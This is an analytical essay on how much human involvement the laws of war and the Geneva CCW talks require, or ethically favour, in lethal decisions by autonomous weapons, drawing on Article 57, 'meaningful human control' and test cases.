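# Minimum and ethically desirable human involvement in lethal decisions by autonomous weapons

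## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Navies have used simple versions for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer systems could operate over wider areas and for longer, and attack people as well as objects. For more than ten years, governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued about how involved humans must be in such attacks. Much of the argument takes place in Geneva, at meetings of the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

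### What makes a weapon autonomous

The nearest thing to an agreed definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that works on what UN documents call "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that its chair kept revising, defines them as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Identifying a target means, roughly, recognising an object as a tank, for example. Selecting it means choosing that object over others, and engaging it means attacking it. Other definitions, including the one in the reference entry *Warfare* (2026), mention only selecting and engaging. Adding "identify" narrows the class a little, because a weapon must perform all three tasks by itself to count. Despite the word "lethal", a system with these abilities still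 counts if it only injures people or destroys equipment.

The GGE adopted the final version on 4 September 2026. Earlier that day the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood it. According to the UN's automatic transcript, the deciding factor is what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or what its designers intended. A weapon that can find and strike targets alone therefore seems to count as autonomous even when its crew chooses to approve every shot.

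The December 2025 draft also had a clause on target parameters, the description of a target that people give a weapon in advance. Under this clause, a weapon can still meet the definition if a human operator sets its parameters. One reason is that somebody always sets them, so excluding such weapons would leave none in the definition. Article 36, a British organisation that works on the legal control of weapons, observed in *Killer Robots* (2013) that nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon without a human setting some parameters of its mission.

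More importantly, parameters describe a kind of target and leave the machine to find the instances. For example, a commander using the SMArt 155, a sensor-fuzed artillery munition, positions the search area shortly before launch. The munition's sensors then scan that area for, say, the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. Article 36 pointed out in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match too. If the munition struck one of these, a human would have chosen the heat signature and the area but not the specific vehicle.

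The September 2026 text makes an exception for attacks on a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that the personnel behind the attack have picked out themselves. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that they had identified. The exception does not cover attacks in which people specify only a category of targets and the system finds targets within it.

This distinction is hard to apply in practice. A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva (2014) described two colleagues disagreeing about whether Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile is autonomous. One said it was, because after launch it changes course as needed and picks out its target by an undisclosed method. The other disagreed because a human preselects the targets. On in den Bosch's reading, the answer would presumably depend on whether the crew had chosen a particular convoy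 or only a type of ship.

Several delegations thought the exception was too generous. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final session, Ireland's delegate objects that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon travels. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets" to "specific group of targets", so that a human would have determined each target in the group. The delegates were still considering the second phrase on the last day.

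### In, on and out of the loop

A second vocabulary describes where the human stands in the cycle that runs from finding a target to firing at it.

With a human in the loop, a person approves each engagement. The Reaper drone works this way. The British government told Parliament in 2012 that all use of the Reaper's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. By then, British crews had fired 293 Hellfire missiles and dropped 52 laser-guided bombs over Afghanistan.

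With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Phalanx, the US Navy's ship-mounted gun for shooting down incoming missiles, works this way when a crew member is watching it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises attacks after the weapon is activated. For example, once the SMArt 155 is in the air, the commander can no longer control what it hits.

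*Warfare* treats the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as one of degree. It puts Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome air defence system out of the loop, even though both may allow human control, because a person's ability to monitor and react falls so far short of the machine's. Treating the difference as one of degree seems right, because the power to stop a weapon is of little use to a supervisor who has no time to exercise it.

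Having a human in the loop also guarantees less than it appears to. The NGO Article 36 imagined an operator who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That operator approves every attack, but only nominally, without the time, information or authority to make a real judgement. The three labels describe the human's position in the process but not the quality of the human's judgement.

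### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Members of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) accept this, and agree that the law places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Four of those duties come up repeatedly.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule on precautions in attack requires planners and commanders to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful.

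The fourth duty, the review of new weapons, applies long before any battle. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The British organisation Article 36 takes its name from this provision. Turkey, one of the states that never joined the protocol, reminded the GGE in September 2026 that it would review weapons only according to its own obligations. Britain carries out reviews but, at least when the organisation wrote in 2013, did not make them public.

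The rules of proportionality and distinction are especially hard for a machine to apply. No formula determines when civilian harm becomes excessive, and the NGO Article 36 regards this as a moral judgement. Distinction depends on circumstances, since the same building or vehicle can be a lawful target at one moment and a protected civilian object at another. Even the British Ministry of Defence, which in 2011 thought fully autonomous attacks could be lawful, called such problems "particularly difficult for a machine to solve".

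Lawyers disagree about how much human involvement these rules imply. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* says that an operator who preselects a target can complete every part of the duty to verify it before launch, while an operator who leaves the selection to the machine cannot. But Lena Trabucco, an international law scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, stresses that the law never explicitly requires human control.

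### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase grew out of an inconsistency in British policy. A 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a human supervisor, who then authorises an attack. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and considered this "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. But in March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control".

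In April 2013, Article 36 compared the two statements and asked what kind of control the minister meant. If setting a few parameters counted as control, the promise ruled out nothing. The organisation called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and outlined the information, human action and accountability this would require.

"Meaningful human control" has been used in two ways from the start, as Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). In one passage of the 2013 paper, it is something the government should commit to and elaborate. In the next, it is a test for prohibition, since Article 36 opposed developing systems that could attack without it. Zamani finds this confusing. There is a similar split in the later debate, in which some people use the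 phrase for the least that a rule should demand and others for something more ambitious.

In November 2013 Article 36 addressed its memorandum to CCW delegates, proposing that the key question was what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the treaty's members agreed that same year to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. The meeting took place in Geneva in May 2014, and "meaningful human control" became one of its main terms.

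Duck of Minerva reported that the states at that meeting agreed that nobody should deploy weapons lacking meaningful human control. This looks too strong, because an informal meeting of experts could not commit anyone, and the United States has since argued that a focus on "control" would obscure the real difficulties. The Pentagon's own directive refers to "appropriate" human judgement. The same post more convincingly calls the concept a rallying point and adds that nobody was clear about what "control" required or what would count as "meaningful".

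*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that as the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people were leaving off the words "over individual attacks". Some spoke of control over weapon systems, others of control over their critical functions. The omission matters because a state could claim control over a system based on how it designed and tested the weapon, even if no human looked at any particular attack. The looser phrase is still in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, put it in the title of *Autonomous weapons*, an appeal to states published on 18 November 2026.

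### The CCW, the GGE and the consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. Its full name refers to weapons "which may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". The treaty is a framework, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Binding rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol, which the members could adopt at one of the Review Conferences they hold every few years.

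The fifth of these conferences, in 2016, set up the GGE, which any member state may attend; the UN's *Final report* (2025) traces its mandate to that decision. The Red Cross and campaign groups also take part in the discussions, but only the states make decisions. In 2023 the members told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant working out the contents first and leaving open whether they would end up in a treaty or in something weaker. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on this between 2024 and 2026 and devoted most of them to in den Bosch's rolling text.

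Under consensus there is no vote, and a proposal passes only if no member formally objects. One state can therefore block what all the others want. A state that does not object may still disagree with the proposal. In September 2026, Turkey was ready to let the GGE's report through, but placed on record its view that the references to human judgement and control set no new legal standard. Austria also joined the consensus. A week later, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate called the outcome well below expectations and complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought changes at the last minute.

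The rule again determined the outcome at the Review Conference that November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block a mandate for treaty negotiations. The conference instead gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

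Delegates to the Geneva talks often argue about two questions at once. One is what minimum human involvement a rule on autonomous weapons should allow, and the other is what involvement would be ethically best, whether or not a rule requires it. A government could consistently accept, as the minimum, a commander who sets the area and the type of target, while holding that it would be best for a person to examine every target before the weapon fires.

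## What separates a minimum threshold from an ethically desirable level of involvement

There are three levels of human involvement to distinguish: the minimum that existing law already sets, the minimum that a proposed treaty could set, and the ethically desirable level.

### Three levels

The legal minimum is the human involvement that the laws of war require. It binds commanders now, whatever the outcome of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. A commander who launches a tank-hunting munition without taking feasible steps to check that it will find tanks rather than tractors falls below this minimum.

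A minimum threshold is the level of human involvement below which a rule would forbid using the weapon. Existing law sets one such threshold, the legal minimum. A proposed new rule that only restated the law would keep that threshold. If the rule instead required a person to confirm every target, its threshold would probably be higher, though lawyers disagree about how much involvement the law already requires. With a higher threshold, an attack that is lawful today could violate the new rule.

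Ethically desirable involvement is the human involvement that moral reasons favour, whether or not any law requires it. It can be less than the most involvement possible, because a ship's crew that insisted on approving each shot against a volley of incoming missiles might die before finishing. So moral reasons can favour less involvement in some attacks than in others, and a badly written treaty could demand more than is ethically desirable.

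An attack that barely meets a minimum threshold is as permissible, under that rule, as one that meets it easily. Desirability, however, comes in degrees. A minute to examine a target is better than ten seconds, and ten minutes is usually better still. Whoever sets a threshold on this scale has to pick a point and justify choosing it over the points just above and below it, as with a speed limit.

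The two also differ in how far others can enforce them. The legal scholar Marcel Senn, in *Ius ancilla ethicae*, observes that legal norms apply to everyone and can be enforced through sanctions, whereas nobody can enforce the ethical norms that people set for themselves. Someone who breaks one of those norms still loses credibility. Senn is writing about individuals, but the point seems to apply to governments too. If a government promises more human control than the law requires and then breaks its promise, critics can embarrass it but usually can't take it to court.

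### Duty, aspiration and the ethical minimum

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), drew a similar line within morality. The morality of duty starts at the bottom, with the basic rules an ordered society needs, such as the rule against killing. People can be condemned for breaking these rules. The morality of aspiration starts at the top, with an idea of human life at its best, and people who fall short of it have failed but are not wrongdoers. Borrowing from Adam Smith, Fuller compared the rules of duty to grammar and the standards of aspiration to critics' advice on fine writing, which is vague and offers no sure method.

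Fuller's main example is gambling for high stakes. Someone judging it from the standpoint of duty would ask how much harm it does, and if they concluded that people have a duty to avoid it, they could draft a law against it by much the same method. Someone judging it from the standpoint of aspiration would ask whether it is worthy of a human being. Fuller thinks the answer to this second question has no direct bearing on the law, because the law cannot compel people to be as good as they could be.

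The same difference affects arguments about weapons. The claim that a machine will mistake civilians for soldiers leads fairly directly to a rule. To get a rule from the claim that a decent army would not leave lethal decisions to a machine, one must also show that armies have a duty not to.

Fuller also imagines a scale that runs from the most basic demands of social life to the highest aspirations, with an "invisible pointer" marking where duty ends. Moralists try to push the pointer up while others try to pull it down, and Fuller calls all moral argument a "great undeclared war" over where it should rest. Much of the argument in Geneva over autonomous weapons fits this description.

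Fuller argues from everyday experience that people can judge what is bad without first knowing what is perfectly good, contrary to a view he traces back to Plato. If a workmate asks for a hammer, you know that a screwdriver or a length of rope won't do, even if you don't know what the job is. Likewise, people with very different ideals of human control can agree that Article 36's button-pressing operator is not controlling the weapon in any useful sense. This is probably the most helpful part of Fuller's account here, because it means that diplomats don't have to agree on an ideal before they can agree on a minimum. Fuller admits that drawing the line is still hard.

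According to Wibren van der Burg's *The Morality of Aspiration*, moral reasons become vaguer, less binding and more open to personal interpretation as one moves from the minimum toward the ideal. In his medical example, if the minimum is set too low, doctors may sacrifice their patients' interests to a higher goal such as medical research. If it is set too high, strict protocols prevent doctors from giving the best treatment in each case, and the fear of lawsuits leads them to practise defensively. A rule on autonomous weapons could likewise be too weak, letting commanders trade civilian lives for speed, or too strict, forbidding a missile defence that saves lives.

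Van der Burg cites a warning by J. H. Jackson, who studied the world trade agreement GATT, that when a treaty combines duties and aspirations, states may start to treat their strict obligations as mere aspirations. Aspirations can also become duties. A Dutch law on medical treatment combined strict rules with a general aspiration, "the care of a good caregiver". Late in the parliamentary debate, an amendment tied this phrase to the existing professional standard, which in van der Burg's view reduced it to one more duty.

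In an 1878 book on the social and ethical significance of law, the jurist Georg Jellinek described law as an ethical minimum, meaning roughly the part of morality that a society must uphold to survive. On this view, a legal threshold can leave out much of what morality recommends without being defective.

But the idea doesn't guarantee that the minimum will be high enough. As Andrew Spadafora notes in *Georg Jellinek on Values and Objectivity in the Legal and Political Sciences* (2015), Jellinek considered a law valid if society accepted it as valid, and he thought this varied over time. For a weapons treaty, that society consists of states, and there may be very little that all of them will accept. Piotr Kosmol, in *Problem „etycznego minimum”* (1983), recalls that the ethical basis of law became an urgent question around the end of the Second World War, after terrible abuses of state law.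 Those abuses show that an accepted rule can still be far too weak.

### Three readings of "ethically desirable"

If a delegate says it would be ethically desirable for a person to look at every target before the weapon fires, this could mean at least three things.

The delegate may mean that commanders have a moral duty to make sure someone looks, even though the law does not require it. On this view, a commander who skipped the check would wrong the people in the area, even if no court could convict. This claim belongs to Fuller's morality of duty, so it is a natural candidate for a new legal rule.

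Alternatively, the delegate may mean that the check is better but optional. A commander would deserve credit for arranging it but would do nothing wrong by omitting it. Military training and professional codes could encourage the practice, but a ban on attacks without it would be hard to justify on this ground alone.

The delegate may also be recommending the check as prudent policy, because mistakes can harm the side that makes them. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre mention an example from early in the 2003 Iraq War, when the US Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft and killed their pilots. A military has reason to prevent such mistakes whatever it thinks about ethics. However, prudence is a weaker reason for the check than duty. Horowitz and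 Scharre point out that militaries generally don't want weapons they can't control, but may tolerate more risk if they think they need such weapons to keep up with their rivals.

These reasons can all apply to the same check, but it matters which one a government has in mind. Two governments could both endorse the delegate's sentence even if one wanted a treaty and the other wanted guidelines it could revise whenever its needs changed.

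### Does control add anything to existing law?

When Horowitz and Scharre reviewed what people had written about meaningful human control, they found two schools of thought about its purpose.

The first school treats human involvement as a principle for designing and using weapons so that their use can comply with the laws of war, not as an additional requirement. It assumes that the same rules determine an attack's legality whether a person strikes directly, fires a remotely operated weapon or sends out a weapon that selects targets by itself.

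The second school, which Horowitz and Scharre call "maximalist", regards the existing laws as necessary but not sufficient. It holds that using an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control should be illegal even if the weapon could comply with all of them. Some want to add meaningful human control as a new principle on a par with distinction and proportionality. Others argue that the principle was always implicit in the law, and that nobody needed to spell it out while all use of force required direct human control.

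Horowitz and Scharre ask the maximalists what problem would remain if a weapon met every existing requirement. They find three concerns in the literature: there might be nobody to hold accountable when the weapon fails, people might stop being morally responsible for killing, and a weapon that is lawful when it works might do enormous harm when it malfunctions. They don't choose between the schools, and in a shorter version for the website Just Security they list the matter as an open question.

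Both schools are describing the minimum level of human involvement, not what is ethically desirable beyond it. The first sets the minimum at what the law requires, and the second sets it higher, usually because its members think the law omits a moral duty. Someone who thinks extra human control is good but optional belongs to neither school.

### Three states, one phrase

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016) reports that some people had concluded that meaningful human control already bound every state as customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as law. Their evidence was that many states had endorsed the idea and hardly anyone had opposed it. If they were right, meaningful human control would already be part of the legal minimum.

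Crootof's own illustration shows why this evidence is weak. Imagine three states that all endorse meaningful human control:

- State X means that an informed human must approve each possible action of the weapon (in the loop).
- State Y means that a human operator must be able to oversee the weapon and veto its actions (on the loop).
- State Z thinks that the original programming can provide enough control by itself (out of the loop, or "off the loop" in Crootof's wording).

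The three states have agreed on a phrase but on almost nothing about which weapons they may use. For example, a munition that searches for and attacks tanks by itself and cannot be recalled would fail X's and Y's tests but could pass Z's.

Crootof cites a report from the 2014 Geneva meeting in which an American delegate implied something close to State Z's position, that humans would of course control autonomous weapons because they are responsible for programming them. The Czech Republic acknowledged the difficulty more openly at the 2015 meeting, saying that decisions to end a life must remain under meaningful human control and that the challenge was to establish what this would entail.

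Crootof thinks existing law should limit how loosely anyone may read "meaningful human control", but also sees some value in the phrase's vagueness. States often find it easier to agree on a broad principle first and argue about the details later, as they did with the right to life despite their differences over abortion and capital punishment. This is a reasonable defence of the phrase as a starting point. It works less well for the phrase as a threshold, because one state would accuse another of breaking the rule and the other would sincerely deny it.

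### Four test cases

X, Y and Z disagree about where the human stands in relation to the loop. Four cases suggest that the human's position is only part of what matters.

- **Case A:** An air defence system protects a ship or base against missiles that arrive within seconds. The crew decides when to activate it, and then supervises it and can switch it off.
- **Case B:** A munition searches an area for tanks. A commander chooses the area and the type of target before launch, and nobody can recall the munition afterwards.
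- **Case C:** A system selects individual people by sensor profile, for example a human shape carrying something shaped like a rifle. A commander chooses the profile, the area and the time, but not the person.
- **Case D:** A machine proposes human targets one after another, and an operator has 20 seconds to approve or reject each of them. The machine cannot fire without approval.

Case D falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system because a human must intervene before every attack. It still belongs with the other cases because many people would regard it as the safe alternative to them.

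Human involvement in lethal decisions by autonomous weapons varies in at least four ways: its timing, the information people have, the time they have to think, and their authority to refuse.

| Case | Timing | Information | Time to think | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: air defence | Before activation, then supervision | What aircraft and missiles to expect nearby | Plenty before activation, seconds during an attack | Crew can leave it off or switch it off, if they react in time |
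| B: tank-hunting munition | Before launch only | The area and type of target, not the specific vehicle | Often minutes or hours | Commander can decide not to launch, but cannot stop it later |
| C: people by profile | Before activation | The area and profile, not the specific person | Often minutes or hours | Commander can decide not to activate it; later control depends on the design |
| D: 20-second approval | Just before each strike | Mainly what the machine displays | 20 seconds | Formally complete; in practice it depends on superiors |

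No case ranks highest in every column. The operator in case D acts at the last moment and looks at a specific person. The commander in case B does neither for a specific tank, but may have spent an hour finding out whether any farmers were driving through the area. Asking which of them is "more involved" makes little sense without saying in what respect.

Several people can also share involvement in an attack. Crootof notes that the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the commander who orders a particular attack and the individual who carries it out each have a different kind of control. They may also control different aspects of the attack, such as why, how, when and where it happens and who or what it harms. In case B, the commander chooses the reason, the weapon and the general area, and the munition determines which object it hits.

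Case A shows that a system can be unobjectionable even when a human has very little time to act during an attack. According to Horowitz and Scharre, at least 30 countries had supervised defences of this kind by 2015, without serious questions about their legality. People exercise control mostly in advance, by setting the rules of engagement and deciding when to turn the system on. The Patriot incident shows that this control can fail, although it doesn't follow that the crew should approve every shot.

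Horowitz and Scharre also think that people can have effective control over "fire and forget" weapons, which nobody can recall after launch, if trained operators understand how the weapon will behave and what its limits are. This only partly supports case B, because in their examples of missiles and torpedoes a person has usually selected the target before firing, whereas in case B the munition selects it.

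Cases B and C are alike in most respects, but many people who would allow B would forbid C. The cases differ mainly in their targets. A tank's shape is fairly good evidence that it is a military objective. A person with a rifle may be a civilian guarding livestock or a soldier trying to surrender. The same amount of human involvement might therefore be enough in case B and too little in case C, which suggests that a single threshold for all weapons would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

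Case D has a human in the loop, so it would satisfy a rule that required only human approval. But at 20 seconds each, one operator could decide on 180 people in an hour. If the operator sees only a blurred image and a label, cannot ask why the machine chose this person, and has to justify every rejection to a superior, the approval is nominal. Crootof calls someone in that position a "human rubber stamp", and probably a legal and moral scapegoat.

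A shortage of time doesn't by itself rule out human control. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see, and that soldiers entering a room may have a fraction of a second. All the pilot's information about the target comes from sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot to be in control, because the pilot combines that information with knowledge of the weapon and the wider situation to judge whether the attack is lawful.

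A sensible minimum would therefore have to require a human who is present, informed and free to refuse. As described, the operator in case D would probably fail it, while the crew in case A could pass without approving any shots. If the operator in case D had been watching the same house for hours, knew who lived there and could refuse without being punished, 20 seconds might be enough.

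## What the laws of war already require of humans

No treaty on the conduct of war mentions human control over autonomous weapons. Any argument that the law already requires it must rely on older rules, mainly Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which covers precautions in attack. These rules do support a minimum level of human control, though a lower one than many campaigners want.

### The argument from Article 57

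The argument runs as follows:

1. The laws of war bind states and people, not machines.
2. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to assess the civilian harm they expect from it and to take feasible precautions against that harm, including in their choice of weapons. It also requires the cancellation or suspension of an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
3. People cannot assess harm in advance without a fair idea of what the weapon will do, and they cannot reduce it without some way of limiting what the weapon does.
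4. So some human involved in the attack must be able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects.

GGE members accept the first premise. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* notes that the United States helped to draft the group's 2019 guiding principles, under which humans cannot delegate to machines their responsibility for obeying the law. The second premise paraphrases the treaty. States that never joined it, such as the United States and Israel, accept broadly similar duties as customary law.

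The third premise is the most open to challenge. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), a law review article, assumes for the sake of argument that machines could obey the rules on distinction and proportionality without direct human oversight, and perhaps apply them more accurately than people do. A commander with such a machine might not need to picture its effects in detail if there were good grounds for believing that it would strike only lawful targets in that particular place.

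The argument holds despite this objection, because the commander still needs those grounds and still has to decide whether to launch. But "anticipating the effects" then means much less than knowing what the weapon will hit.

### Why a human need not approve each target

Article 57 applies to attacks, and one attack can include many strikes. A commander who orders an artillery barrage assesses it as a whole, and the law does not require a new decision for each shell.

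The assessment also concerns what the attacker can reasonably expect. In the United Nations transcript of the GGE's final session, Singapore's delegate describes the legal standard as prospective and "not of perfect prediction". An attack does not become unlawful just because a careful assessment turns out to be wrong.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack seems to offer a stronger argument for having a human watch throughout, but Article 57 does not name the person who must cancel. Every weapon also has a point of no return, as Finland's delegate observed, and an artillery officer who cannot call back a shell has not broken the law. The delegate thought an autonomous weapon might have an advantage here, because its onboard systems could abort the attack when humans no longer could.

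Norway took a stricter view, though it did not ask for approval of each target. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and the Norwegian delegate argued that this means reassessing an attack when circumstances change. A judgement made before activation may therefore be enough for only some attacks. People do not have to steer the weapon continuously, but if the law requires a new judgement during an attack, they must be able to act on it then.

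Norway's reading of the article seems the most careful. It would allow an air defence gun that fires for thirty seconds but count against a weapon that roams out of contact for a day.

### How governments and scholars read the same rules

According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the GGE in September 2026 that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Similarly, a farmer burning stubble doesn't direct each flame, but can control the fire's effects by choosing a still day and cutting a firebreak to protect the neighbour's barn. The ICRC sees the requirement as a consequence of existing rules on anticipating, directing and limiting a weapon's effects.

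The United States objects to treating "control" as a legal requirement. According to Varella (2025), *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, the US delegation said at a meeting on 28 May 2025 that human control was a new term, that states understood it in different ways, and that neither treaties nor customary law required it. The delegation added that controlling a weapon was one way to comply with the law, but not the only one.

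Yet in September 2026 the same government listed three measures that it considers "always necessary" under the existing rules on attacks:

- using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, through which people apply the rules
- assessing the weapon's anticipated effects
- taking measures that limit civilian harm.

In the American view, feasibility affects how thorough these measures must be, but not whether commanders must take them. A commander with two minutes can do less assessment than one with two days, but still has to do some. Feasibility can, however, determine whether anyone must monitor the weapon, intervene or deactivate it, because sometimes nobody can. The US delegate thought it too weak to say that people "can" limit the effects, because the rules sometimes require them to.

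The American and ICRC readings of the law are closer than the dispute over "control" suggests. Under both, humans must foresee and limit the effects of an attack. The two sides disagree more about whether humans must always be able to deactivate a weapon, as the ICRC believes, or only where feasible.

The United States still has a reason to resist the word "control". If control became a separate legal standard, a commander could follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions and yet break the law. Zamani, writing for the Lieber Institute, quotes the American view that no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The Pentagon does call for appropriate human judgement in its directive, but as policy rather than law.

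According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), Pakistan replied to objections of this kind in 2026 by arguing that states should ask whether the proposed safeguards can meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words already appear in the law. This is a good argument for new law, but it doesn't refute the American claim about existing law.

Britain's position is between the two. In May 2025, according to Varella, its delegation accepted that the law does not expressly require human control, but said such control was essential for complying with the law. In September 2026 it explained the connection through Article 57, which requires judgements about expected effects and military advantage. Armed forces carry out those judgements through "measures of control", which can apply to the people, the weapon or how they use it. For example, a commander may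 judge that an attack is lawful only if it stays north of a river. Software that keeps the munition there would then be a measure of control.

Pakistan's delegate pointed to a difficulty with the talk of giving effect to judgements. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the law requires only care, a diligent commander could comply while using a weapon that nobody can constrain, whereas a requirement of capacity would mean that commander needs a different weapon. The argument from Article 57 favours capacity, because a person who cannot limit a weapon's effects cannot carry out the precautions, however conscientious they are.

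Israel's reading requires the least of the person using the weapon. Its delegate denied that the law requires a human determination for each use, and said that people could exercise judgement through a system's design and parameters as well as through mission planning. Design choices can help, but an engineer working years in advance cannot know which village will lie beside the target. Article 57 also places its duties on those who plan or decide on the attack, so somebody still seems to need to make a judgement about that particular attack.

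Others read the same rules more strictly. At the 2025 meeting, Human Rights Watch said that a person must judge proportionality at the time of the specific attack, "not long before". This is persuasive for attacks in towns, where the facts change from minute to minute, but less so as a general rule, because Article 57 sets no maximum interval between the judgement and the strike.

Sri Lanka's delegate went further in September 2026 and called indirect control a loophole. The delegate argued that machines cannot do the reasoning needed to weigh proportionality or recognise a surrender. The delegate also argued that war crimes law depends on a person's intent and knowledge, which would be hard to prove against a commander if control became purely technical. The claim about machine reasoning may not stay true as technology changes. The difficulty of proving intent and knowledge is a reason to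 want closer control, but it doesn't show that existing law requires it.

Shany and Shereshevsky think the structure of the laws of war could support a stricter duty, a requirement of meaningful human control. These laws permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never oblige them to. If an autonomous weapon strikes every lawful target it finds, no human has the chance to hold back from a particular strike.

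One might reply that the commander already exercised this choice by deciding to launch. Permission to do something does not usually create a duty to reconsider it at every step. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that it is difficult to call autonomous weapons unlawful under current rules, and they cite the legal scholar Eric Talbot Jensen, who argues that the law does not require direct human control. To support their argument, they need a more general principle, the Martens Clause.

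### Why a wider search demands more

Nobody can recall the tank-hunting munition in case B. One such munition might search 1 square kilometre for 10 minutes, and another might search 100 square kilometres for 10 hours. The second searches 100 times the area for 60 times as long, so area multiplied by time is 6,000 times greater.

Suppose that a civilian vehicle the sensors could mistake for a tank appears in each square kilometre once every 100 hours on average. The commander should expect such a vehicle to turn up in roughly one out of 600 small searches. During the large search, the commander should expect ten on average, so at least one is almost certain to appear.

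This does not make the second attack 6,000 times as dangerous, because a munition with a single warhead can hit only one wrong target, and a longer search will probably find more tanks as well as more tractors. Norway and Nigeria wanted to keep a limit on the number of engagements partly for this kind of reason. The danger also depends on the place. Ireland suggested in 2025 that weapons might need less direct control on the open sea than in a town, and 100 square kilometres of sea may well contain fewer civilians than one square kilometre of city.

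A larger search area gives the commander more to check before launch, and that check can go out of date during a long search. If a drone shows an empty road at six in the morning, the commander can probably rely on that for 10 minutes. But there may be a school bus on the road by eight, and the munition will still be searching at four in the afternoon.

In both attacks, Article 57 requires feasible precautions against the harm that the commander can expect. But precautions that are enough for the small search may be far from enough for the large one. The commander might need more reconnaissance, a smaller search area that excludes the roads, or a weapon that can receive an order to stop.

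The large search is 6,000 times the size of the small one. The law surely doesn't require 6,000 separate decisions, but a commander who made only one, with no more information than the small search needed, would struggle to show that they had done everything feasible.

A longer time in the air also makes it harder to excuse using a munition that cannot be recalled. An attacker has little chance to learn anything new during a shell's flight of under a minute, but could learn a great deal over 10 hours and be unable to act on it. If a recallable weapon was available and would have done the job, choosing one that could not be recalled may breach the duty to take precautions in selecting weapons.

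However, a radio link alone is not enough, because it can fail. Zamani mentions that the remote control of Russia's Uran-9 combat robot often malfunctioned in Syria. A commander who expects the link to fail needs limits that work without it.

None of this sets a maximum area or duration. The United States says that the law imposes no abstract time limits on weapons, and the ICRC gives no figures for the measures it considers compulsory. Both positions are compatible with a legal minimum of human involvement that rises with the expected danger.

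A flexible minimum is hard to enforce. Sri Lanka's delegate warned that militaries could cite the operational context to justify weaker control. Human Rights Watch also worried that weapons intended for empty areas would eventually end up elsewhere.

### Does the Martens Clause turn ethics into law?

The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in situations for which the treaties have no specific rule. The wording sounds like an invitation to bring ethics into the law. In September 2026 Armenia called the clause an important part of the framework for autonomous weapons, and Pakistan said that it raised questions that the targeting rules did not fully address.

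On the more ambitious reading, the clause can create obligations, and Shany and Shereshevsky set out how this might work. Because no specific rule allows or forbids autonomous weapons, interpreters may fill the gap with the principle of humanity. If humanity in war depends on people being able to choose not to kill, the principle requires meaningful human control. A moral reason for human involvement would then become part of the legal minimum without a new treaty.

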